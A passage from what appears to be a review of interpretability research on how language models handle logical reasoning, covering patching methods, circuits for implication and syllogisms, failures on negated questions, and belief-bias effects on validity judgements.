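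Neither measure rules out the possibility that the patch only damaged the model. If a patch destroyed the information about B and left the model undecided between True and False, the probability difference would rise from −0.6 to 0, which is 43% of the gap. The 50% in the example is therefore weak evidence by itself. A stronger test would be to patch in the opposite direction, by copying the corrupted run's value into the clean run. If the model then confidently answers "False", damage alone is an unlikely explanation.

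### From components to a circuit

Patching a component normally affects everything after it. *Path patching* limits the effect to one connection. Suppose head X affects the answer, and head Y reads X's output. X might act only through Y, or it might affect the answer directly while Y amplifies the effect. Path patching can distinguish these cases, unlike ordinary patching, because it changes only what Y receives from X.

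To find a circuit, researchers patch components one at a time, keep those with large effects, and use path patching to find how they connect. They then test the whole set. The circuit is *necessary* if removing it ruins the model's performance, and *sufficient* if the model still performs well when everything else is neutralised. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit can pass both tests without being the smallest one that does.

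A high score can also be misleading. Some attention heads consistently make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can appear to recover the model's full performance even when it also lacks several heads that make the correct answer more likely.

### Two circuits for logic from 2024

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for a circuit that handles implication. A typical prompt gave two rules ("A or B implies C. D implies E.") and three facts ("A is true. B is false. D is true."), then asked for the truth value of C. Given a few worked examples, the models wrote a short proof that started with the relevant fact. Hong and colleagues studied how the models chose the proof's first word. Asking about E instead of C changes the correct first word from "A" to "D", so the researchers used this change as the corruption.

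In Gemma-2-9B, they found 13 attention heads in four groups:

- *Locating heads* find the rule that the question is about. One gave over 85% of its attention to that rule's conclusion.
- *Mover heads* carry this information to the position where the proof begins.
- *Fact-processing heads* attend to the facts that the rule needs.
- *Decision heads* attend to the variable that should open the proof.

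To test sufficiency, they let only these heads respond to the original question and fixed every other head's output at its value for the changed question. The table shows how much of the model's normal logit difference remained.

| Heads left running normally | Share of the normal logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 |
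| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 |

A value of −1 means the model favours the answer to the changed question as strongly as it normally favours the right one. All four groups are therefore necessary. The 94% is an average over prompts and doesn't show that the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

Hong and colleagues tested the locating heads by swapping the order of the two rules, which changes the relevant rule's position but not the answer. As expected, the swap affected the locating heads most. They also found similar groups of heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B. The larger Gemma model had additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affect the answer when the connective changes.

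In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. To locate the circuit behind these completions, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises.

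Early heads in the circuit find "A are" in the first premise and promote the wrong answer, B, which is the letter that followed it there. Other heads detect that B appears twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B. Later heads then carry C to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues confirmed the suppression with the logit lens, which showed that the layer-11 head lowers the logit of whichever letter it attends to.

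They describe this as error correction, unlike an expert's systematic use of inference rules. It may not be logical inference. Suppressing the repeated term B is enough to make the model favour C over B, and doing the same might make it favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", where "All A are C" does not follow. They tested the circuit only on valid syllogisms, of 15 forms. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%, but it failed the test of necessity, sufficiency or both on ten of the other eleven.

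Hong's and Kim's circuits have little in common, even though both tasks involve chaining statements. One circuit looks up a rule and the facts it needs, while the other cancels a misleading repetition. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so we can't tell whether the circuits differ because of the type of logic, the size of the model, or the wrong answer each study used for comparison.

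### Choosing each step of a written proof

Both studies examined a single word, whereas Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that write out several steps in a compact symbolic format. The models were confident about most of the tokens they wrote, but less confident when deciding which established fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

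Nguyen and colleagues patched heads on prompts that changed each kind of decision and selected the most influential ones, about 3% of all heads. When they set these heads' outputs to zero, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Doing the same to a random 3% of heads did far less damage.

The models also fell to roughly chance level on two established logic tests, though they still produced steps in the right format. Removing all of the heads also reduced scores on a general knowledge test by considerably more than removing random heads did, so these heads are not only for logic. The paper's introduction calls that reduction slight, which doesn't fit well with its results.

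### Eleven rules in four models

Chen and colleagues built a dataset called *PropLogic-MI* to test whether models organise logical reasoning in a common way. It contains 20,000 clean and corrupted pairs covering 11 rules of propositional logic, including De Morgan's laws and double negation. About half need one step of reasoning and the rest need two. Each pair came in two versions, one with the facts first and one with the expression first. The team tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had to answer True or False without writing out any reasoning.

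The first experiment ablated parts of the prompt, layer by layer. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the query in late layers. This order was the same in all four models and both versions of the prompt, though the three stages were closer together when the prompt began with the expression. If the stages merely followed the order of the text, the expression stage would have come before the facts stage in that version.

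Patching showed that information gathers at *boundary tokens*, the words or symbols that end a part of the prompt. When the facts came before the expression, the largest effects came from patching the stated truth values in early layers, the end of the expression in middle layers and the end of the query in late layers. The method nearly guarantees the first and last results, so the main finding is the middle-layer effect at the end of the expression. Patching can't test for this effect when the expression comes first, because the model processes the expression before the changed fact.

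In Chen and colleagues' experiment, information about the facts had reached the end of the expression before the query began, whereas Hong and colleagues found that their models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question. The tasks may explain the difference, because Hong and colleagues' prompts contained two rules and only the question showed which one mattered.

On harder problems, the models kept using the original facts into later layers. Chen and colleagues measured how much patching the stated truth values in late layers still affected the answer, and compared this with how often the models failed on each rule. The correlation averaged 0.45. They suggest that a model uses the facts again when it has not passed everything forward.

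They also sorted influential attention heads into three roles by where the heads attend. *Splitting heads* attend to the commas between clauses, *transmission heads* gather information within a part of the prompt, and *fact-retrieval heads* attend back to the stated truth values. In Qwen3-8B, 370 of the 1,152 heads received one of these labels when the facts came first in the prompt, so this description is much broader than Hong and colleagues' 13-head circuit.

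Chen and colleagues then ablated the most influential heads in each role. The table shows the average change in the probability difference for Qwen3-14B with the facts first. A negative number means a shift away from the correct answer.

| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
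| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

The labelled heads clearly matter more than the random ones. Chen and colleagues also say that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads however many heads are removed, but in the first two rows transmission heads matter more.

The evidence for specialised heads is weaker in the other model families. Removing eight heads from any one role reduced Llama's accuracy from 60.2% to about 55%, and removing more made almost no further difference. Mistral's accuracy collapsed even when the removed heads were chosen at random. All four models have heads with similar attention patterns, but the Qwen3 models are the only ones where the ablations show that these heads have a special role.

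These experiments also don't show where a model works out that "not A or not B" is true. They mostly trace how attention heads move information, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the MLP layers compute. Those layers might store the facts, apply the connectives or combine the results. Hong and colleagues found that most MLP layers had little effect on their task, but in that task the models only had to choose the first fact in the proof.

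### An account of correct answers only

Chen and colleagues used only the pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly. Because the corruption always reverses the correct answer, the share of pairs they kept is the model's joint accuracy on pairs of questions with opposite answers.

| Model | Clean prompts right, facts first | Both versions right, facts first | Both versions right, expression first |
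|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 40.0% |

The mechanisms Chen and colleagues describe are therefore those at work when a model is both correct and consistent. When the facts come first, this restriction excludes about a quarter of the pairs for the Qwen3 models and more than 60% for the others. Chen and colleagues state that they do not address how models fail, or whether different models fail in the same way.

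The selection also favours easy rules. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 99.8% of clean questions about commutativity ("A and B" is equivalent to "B and A"), but 64.0% of those about contradictions such as "A and not A". Some of the selected answers may be lucky guesses, since a model that guessed at random between two answers would get both versions of a question right a quarter of the time.

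The selection is practical because if a model answers "True" to both prompts, there may be almost no difference between its outputs for a patch to restore. Tracing a contradiction requires a different kind of pair, in which a model answers a question correctly but an equivalent reformulation incorrectly. These pairs are harder to patch because reformulating a question usually changes its length and word order, so a position in one prompt may have no counterpart in the other.

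## Why do models fail on negated questions?

Researchers found most of the circuits described so far by studying correct answers. Two teams have also studied wrong answers, using prompts that contain "not" or a similar word. Both found that negation changes a model's computation even when the answer is wrong, but they disagree about why the change isn't enough to produce the right answer.

### A preference that shifts without reversing

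*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who built the metamorphic test) tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the model has to continue "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model is right if it gives the correct candidate the higher logit.

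| Model (all figures in %) | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Preference shifted the right way | Negated prompts right, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

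The fourth column compares the two prompts in a pair. Suppose the logit of "frog" exceeds that of "dog" by 4 after the positive prompt and by 1 after the negated one. The preference has shifted towards "dog", as it should, but "frog" still has the higher logit. The shift went the right way in over 95% of pairs, yet accuracy on negated prompts stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so this happened often.

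These two figures alone don't establish Zhou and colleagues' inference that the models can process negation but something else outweighs it. If "not" only cancelled the effect of "amphibian" and made "frog" and "dog" equally likely, the preference would still shift the right way in most pairs, and accuracy would still be about 50%. OLMo-2, whose developers released copies saved during training, provides better evidence of a bias. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training before recovering and levelling off, so during the drop the model was favouring the positive answer rather than guessing.

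### Restricting what late layers can read

To find what outweighs the negation, the team restricted the attention heads in later layers with a method called *Attention Sink*, which lets a token attend only to itself and the first token in the prompt. Heads that aren't useful for a given prompt tend to attend to its first token anyway, since it carries no content. The restriction stops late heads from moving information about "amphibian" to the end of the prompt but leaves the MLP layers working. It should disturb the model less than deleting the heads would, because the last token already gives 64–80% of its attention to these two positions.

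Zhou and colleagues tried applying the restriction from each layer to the end of the model. The best starting layer was in the second half of every model, and it raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64.2% and 68.7%. Reading an answer from a middle layer with the logit lens raised accuracy less, to between 53.6% and 61.6%.

Cutting off information cannot add knowledge to a model. If the answer improves, the rest of the model must already have favoured the right answer, and the late heads must have been making it less likely. Zhou and colleagues call them *shortcut heads* because they seem to promote words associated with "amphibian" with or without "not" before it. The experiment restricts all the heads in a layer together, so it doesn't show which ones are responsible. The gains are probably also somewhat inflated, because the team chose each model's best layer using the same prompts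 it used to measure accuracy.

Even with the restriction, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The restriction removed 38% of Mistral's errors, lowering its error rate from 54.8% to 34.1%, but only 18–19% of the errors in the two Qwen models. Late attention therefore accounted for a minority of the failures in all six models in this test. Shortcuts may also exist in MLP layers or earlier heads, and in some cases the negation itself may be too weak. Some errors also reflect the choice of candidate answers. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy without any restriction was 4 to 8 points higher.

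The restriction lowers accuracy on positive prompts only slightly. At the layer that worked best for negation, this accuracy was already close to its normal level, though the later heads still contributed to it. But it measures only which of two candidate words the model prefers, not whether the model could still write a coherent paragraph or recall a fact from earlier in a conversation, both of which depend on attention.

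### Suppressing "gas" or constructing "not gas"

Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model processes negation when it gets it right, for example when completing "A substance that is not a gas is a". The *suppression* hypothesis is that the model promotes substances in general and then demotes the gases. The *construction* hypothesis is that it builds a representation of "not gas" that itself promotes solids and liquids. Earlier interpretability work favoured suppression because it had found attention heads that lower the logits of the words they attend to.

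The team traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found evidence of both. In Llama it goes roughly as follows.

1. Early attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the vector there whether the word is negated.
2. Attention heads around layer 14 carry the result to the end of the prompt. Restricting them sharply reduces accuracy on negated prompts, whereas restricting those around layer 17 improves it.
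3. MLP layers, roughly from 17 to 25, turn the result into a specific answer.

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle heads' outputs. For "not gas" the outputs promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". A language model then searched the ten most promoted tokens in each of nine layers for words related to "not Y" and found at least one in more than 80% of prompts. Among the most demoted tokens, it found words related to Y in just over 30% of prompts. The team concludes that models use both mechanisms, with construction playing the larger role.

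The percentages make the comparison look clearer than it is. Far more words can count as related to "not Y" than to Y, and with 90 tokens to search, some will fit by accident. In a worked example from the annotating model's instructions, "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable" because such things don't decompose. Running the same search on the positive prompts would show how often it succeeds when the prompt contains no negation. The search also only describes what the heads' outputs promote. It doesn't test whether the answer depends more on the promotion or on the demotion.

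The MLP evidence is similar. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 sparse autoencoder features for each of 20 prompts. For 8 of the prompts, they found interpretable features that promoted the right answer. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, for example, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

A negated concept doesn't disappear. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that telling a model not to mention something made the model more likely to mention it. Early layers suppressed the forbidden word, but a few middle-layer attention heads amplified it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily the concept could be recovered from a model's internal values. A concept the model was told to suppress was far easier to recover than an absent one, but harder to recover than one the prompt simply mentioned. The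 two results are compatible because the first concerns the model's output and the second its internal values. Both studies tested instructions rather than statements, so their prompts only loosely resemble "an animal that is not an amphibian".

### Repeating "Madrid"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing benchmarks, covering facts, reasoning and images, and negated them by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a correct answer. A model that answers "Madrid" to both has contradicted itself. After filtering, they had 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

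They looked at the pairs for which a model answered the original question correctly, and checked whether its answer changed for the negated question. If it did, they checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city when the question asked for one.

| Model (all figures in %) | Originals right | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
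| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the best open one. Llama and OLMo were tested on only the four text benchmarks, so their averages are not strictly comparable with the other models' averages. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, but on a sample it agreed with people in 98% of decisions about whether a model had repeated itself.

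These are strange questions to ask. Yoon and colleagues filtered them for grammar and clear meaning, but told the judge to ignore whether they sounded natural. Someone asked "What isn't the capital of India?" might suspect a typing error and answer "New Delhi" to be helpful. Some of the models' repeated answers may come from treating the question this way rather than from an inability to process "not". Figures for how people answer the same questions would help settle this, but the study reports none.

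Models were more likely to repeat their original answer to a negated question when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied. One might expect confidence to help, because a model that is confident the capital is Madrid has a clear answer to rule out. Models also tended to reuse the same answer for each type of negated question, which Yoon and colleagues call *negation bias*. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that they could compare, the model was less likely to change its original answer if it was also the one the model tended to reuse.

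### From the negation to another answer

Yoon and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3-12B, starting with cases where the model gave a suitable alternative. They used activation patching to trace the effect of the negation through the prompt. The effect first reached the words that specify the type of answer ("the capital of") in layers 8–11. In layers 22–25, it moved from those and other words to the end of the prompt. Very little of it moved directly from "not" to the end.

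Yoon and colleagues took the vectors at the end of each prompt and subtracted the one for the original question from the one for its negated version. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Their average cosine similarity to the mean difference reached 0.853 in layer 22 (1 would mean identical directions). The researchers call this direction the *negation signal*. Subtracting the mean difference from a negated question's vector made the model return to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The same direction works for capitals, colours and names, so it doesn't specify an answer.

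According to the paper, later layers respond to the signal in three ways. Some attention heads attend less to the word that identifies the original answer ("Spain"), which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and promote cities in general. Individual units in the MLP layers, called *neurons*, then promote a default answer within that category, such as "Paris".

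To test these components, the team set them to the values they would have had without the negation and measured how much of the negation's effect this undid. The effect is the change in the original answer's log-probability relative to the alternative's.

| Components restored | Share of the negation's effect undone | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
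| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The chosen components clearly matter, but restoring all of them leaves about two-thirds of the effect, so they explain only part of it. The evidence for their separate roles is also mixed. Yoon and colleagues write that removing the output of a category head lowers the model's preference for answers across the whole category. Yet when they removed one such head, the log-probability of the original answer rose by 1.47, more than quadrupling its probability, while the alternative's fell. If the head supported all cities equally, removing it should have lowered the model's preference for "Madrid" too.

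The neurons seem to suppress more than they promote. Doubling the changes that negation caused in them lowered the log-probability of the original answer, "Madrid", by 8.26 and that of the alternative, "Paris", by 1.06, so "Paris" gained on "Madrid" mainly because "Madrid" fell so much.

In other models, the signal is weaker or is in a different place. Subtracting it at layer 24 of Llama 3.1-8B had no measurable effect on the answers. In a follow-up on factual questions, subtracting it at layer 14 of the same model undid 21% of the negation's effect, and subtracting it at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B undid only 5%.

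### Why the original answer survives

When the model fails, the same changes occur but are smaller. One head in layer 31 normally gives over a third of its attention to words like "Spain". When the question was negated, this share fell to 8.6% if the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% if it gave the same answer. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the mechanism operates in both cases but is sometimes too weak to overcome a well-supported answer.

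They then strengthened this suppression in 606 cases where Gemma 3-12B had repeated its answer. Removing what five attention heads read from words like "Spain" left the answer unchanged in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons left it unchanged in 58.6%, and doing both in 57.6%. In the other three models, 54–67% of failures persisted after the combined intervention. Weak suppression by these components can therefore explain some of the failures, but more than half remain even after strengthening it substantially.

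The link with confidence is also unexplained. If models repeat confident answers under negation because they retrieve them more strongly, the heads that read "Spain" should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. Tests found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-4B the support was significantly lower in failures.

### Training a larger shift

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training* (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already causes in the model's logits and exaggerates it:

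$$\tilde z = z_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{original}}), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

Here $z_{\text{original}}$ and $z_{\text{negated}}$ are the logits for the first answer token on the original and negated questions. The method picks the smallest $\beta$ for which some other answer scores higher than the original answer by as much as the original answer led the next-best one before the negation.

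Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 7 on the original question, and that negation changes them to 8 and 7.5. "Paris" must now lead by 3, as "Madrid" did originally. Multiplying the changes by $\beta = 2.4$ achieves this, giving targets of 5.2 for "Madrid" and 8.2 for "Paris". If "Paris" had started at 4 and negation had caused the same changes, the required lead would be 6 and $\beta$ would be 4.8, so a more confident original answer needs a larger correction. The model learns to match the targets on negated questions, while a penalty keeps its answers to ordinary questions the same.

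The team trained Gemma 3-12B on questions from one of the six benchmarks, PopQA, where the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table shows results on the other five benchmarks for the team's method and three standard ones. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to give a particular alternative, *unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of the original answer, and *direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative over the original.

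| Method (all figures in %) | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Answer diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

*Answer diversity* is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category, and *general ability* is an average over four unrelated tests. DPO almost always changed the answer, but nearly half of its new answers were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than ALiT in the first two columns, but it kept giving the same few answers.

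This habit matters when the favourite is the answer to be avoided. In such cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. Where the favourite was a different answer, ALiT raised the share from 53.2% to 67.1%. These figures do not fit ALiT's overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, which should lie between the rates for the two groups but are higher than both. The breakdown may come from other questions or another version of the training, so it is unclear how well ALiT handles the hardest cases.

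The method worked better than these alternatives on this task, but that is weak evidence for the diagnosis. Any method that moves probability from the original answer to others of the same kind should reduce repetition, whatever the cause. Supervised fine-tuning did so about as often without using the model's own negation signal.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Both studies find that negation first affects the content words of the prompt, and that its effect reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. For Llama 3.1-8B, they give similar locations, around layers 13 and 14. Both also find that models partly suppress the original concept and partly promote something else, and that this process leaves a trace even when the answer is wrong.

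Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate shortcut in late attention, which overrides a correct computation. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the computation itself, which may suppress the answer it should exclude too little, or even promote it. They also give suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues do.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement about construction. "Not in Asia" and "not a gas" suggest particular alternatives, such as America and solids, so a model has something to construct. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes one city and leaves thousands, none of them closely associated with the phrase, so a model can do little more than suppress "Madrid" and fall back on some other city.

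The studies also used different models and measures. Zhou and colleagues tested base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and compared the logits of two possible next words in an unfinished sentence. Yoon and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models and judged their written answers. A base model could fail the first test because it continues the sentence with a familiar association, while an instruction-tuned model could fail the second because it treats "not" as a mistake.

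The shortcut and the incomplete suppression might also be the same mechanism. In both studies, late attention heads bring in information that supports the original answer, which helps on a positive prompt but hurts on a negated one. This could be described as a shortcut that overrides the negation, or as retrieval that the negation failed to switch off. However, removing what Yoon and colleagues' five heads read from words like "Spain" fixed only 5% of Gemma 3-12B's failures, much less than expected if late retrieval were the main cause. That test covered only five heads, though, whereas Zhou and colleagues restricted every head in the late layers. Neither team reports applying this broader restriction to "What is not the capital of Spain?", which would test the idea directly.

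### Negation heads in GPT-2

An older and smaller model gives a less certain picture. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, used activation patching on GPT-2 Small with 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. They traced its sensitivity to negation to a few attention heads in layers 4–6. Their score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one:

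$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

They count a positive score as a failure, which gives GPT-2 a failure rate of 100% on sentences about capitals. But whether a positive score is a failure depends on the target. If the target is "Paris" and the sentence begins "The capital of France is", inserting "not" should make "Paris" less likely, so a positive score would be a success.

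When Al Mofael and colleagues zeroed the heads, the score rose on their own sentences but fell on an outside benchmark from 0.762 to 0.755, a change of less than 1% in the ratio of the two probabilities. Because this second effect is tiny and in the opposite direction, it only weakly supports their conclusion that the circuit generalises. The experiments suggest that these heads affect the score, but don't show that the heads compute negation.

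### Double negation and contraposition

None of these studies explains why GPT-5.4-mini fails on double negations or contrapositives. Zhou and colleagues used prompts with a single negation and no conditionals, as did Yoon and colleagues. Al Mofael and colleagues list double negation as future work. Chen and colleagues included double negation in their propositional experiments, but analysed only pairs that the model answered correctly.

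The closest evidence comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, who gave models a statement and a claim and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Either sentence could contain "did not". Their hypothesis is that the model checks whether the two sentences describe the same event and, if they do, whether both affirm it or both deny it. They write this as a product:

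$$r = m \cdot p_1 \cdot p_2$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the events match and 0 if not, and each $p$ is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. If "John did not visit PlaceA" is both the statement and the claim, the two −1 values multiply to +1, so the answer is "true".

Qwen3-8B was almost always right on these problems, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini was right somewhat less often. In both models, Doan and colleagues found a part of the internal vector at the end of the claim that seems to record whether the sentences agree. When they replaced it with the same part from another prompt, the hypothesis correctly predicted whether the answer would change in over 99% of cases. A version of this part learned only from "did not" also worked for other forms of negation, including "it is not the case that".

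This shows that a fairly small model can relate two negations correctly in a simple setting. The model only has to detect that two sentences agree, and sentences that both contain "did not" also look alike. Undoing a double negation is a different task because, in a sentence such as "It is not the case that it is not raining", one negation applies to the other and there is no second sentence to compare. The paper also notes that, when the events match, the vector it reports cannot be told apart from a plain decision between "true" and "false".

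The models did worse on sentences from ordinary text. Doan and colleagues used 155 groups of four problems, each combining an affirmative or negated statement with an affirmative or negated claim. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the individual problems right, but got all four right in only 54.8% of groups. Phi-4 Mini got 54.8% of the individual problems right, and all four in 18.1% of groups.

Contraposition is even further from what these studies tested. In the second rain question, the model has to work backwards from "it is raining" through the rule "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". It could fail by losing track of a "not" or by reading the rule in the wrong direction, and single-negation prompts can't distinguish these errors. For double negation, a simple experiment would be to add a second "not" and see whether Yoon and colleagues' negation signal reverses, grows or stays the same.

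## Why does believable content sway a model's judgement of validity?

A model can also give contradictory judgements about arguments that share a logical form and differ only in subject. Validity depends on form alone, so a model that judges an argument about dogs to be valid should judge one of the same form about cats to be valid too. The table shows a valid and an invalid form, each with a believable and an unbelievable conclusion.

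| Form | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid:** all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C | All labradors are dogs. All dogs are canines. So all labradors are canines. | All labradors are dogs. All dogs are cats. So all labradors are cats. |
| **Invalid:** all A are B, all C are B, so all A are C | All labradors are canines. All dogs are canines. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are canines. All poodles are canines. So all labradors are poodles. |

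Anyone who judged these arguments by their conclusions would get the top-left and bottom-right arguments right and the other two wrong. The bottom-left argument is invalid, though it is tempting to accept because all three of its statements are true. It has the same form as the poodle argument, which has true premises and a false conclusion.

A *content effect* is a shift in validity judgements caused by how believable the content is. Psychologists, who first found this effect in people, call it *belief bias*.

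### Measuring the effect

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. A conclusion counted as believable if it was true in the real world. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy was as follows.

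| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid arguments | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The content effect (CE) is the average advantage in accuracy when belief points to the right answer:

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.000 - 0.609) + (0.980 - 0.675)\big] = 0.348$$

A believable conclusion made the model about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid". If each believable argument were paired with an unbelievable one of the same form, the model would have to give different verdicts on at least 35% of the pairs, averaged over valid and invalid forms.

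A content effect of 1 means that believability determines every verdict. A model can score 0 without reasoning well, for example by calling every argument valid.

### People and earlier models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. People also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

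Lampinen and colleagues wrote new questions and gave them to people and to five models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief agreed with logic. On an easier task, which included completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", they found no significant effect of belief on accuracy, so belief seems to matter more when the logic is hard.

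Models also make human-like errors that don't depend on belief. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) used syllogisms whose terms have no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. PaLM 2 models also had trouble with this syllogism.

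On premises that have a valid conclusion, the best PaLM 2 model scored about 75% and people about 50%. But the models almost never answered "nothing follows", which is correct for 37 of the 64 possible pairs of premises. A model unaffected by content could therefore still judge validity poorly.

### What newer models do

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 newer models, and the table shows seven of them. If the four kinds of argument are equally common, the gap in the last column is the content effect in percentage points.

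| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree (%) | Accuracy when they conflict (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.8 |

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* reports an average gap of 10.8 points across all 14 models. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since GPT-OSS-20B has a much smaller gap than Llama 3.3 70B.

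If a model is nearly always right, its accuracy can differ only slightly between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict, even when its errors follow a strong pattern. All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, for example, were on arguments where the two conflicted.

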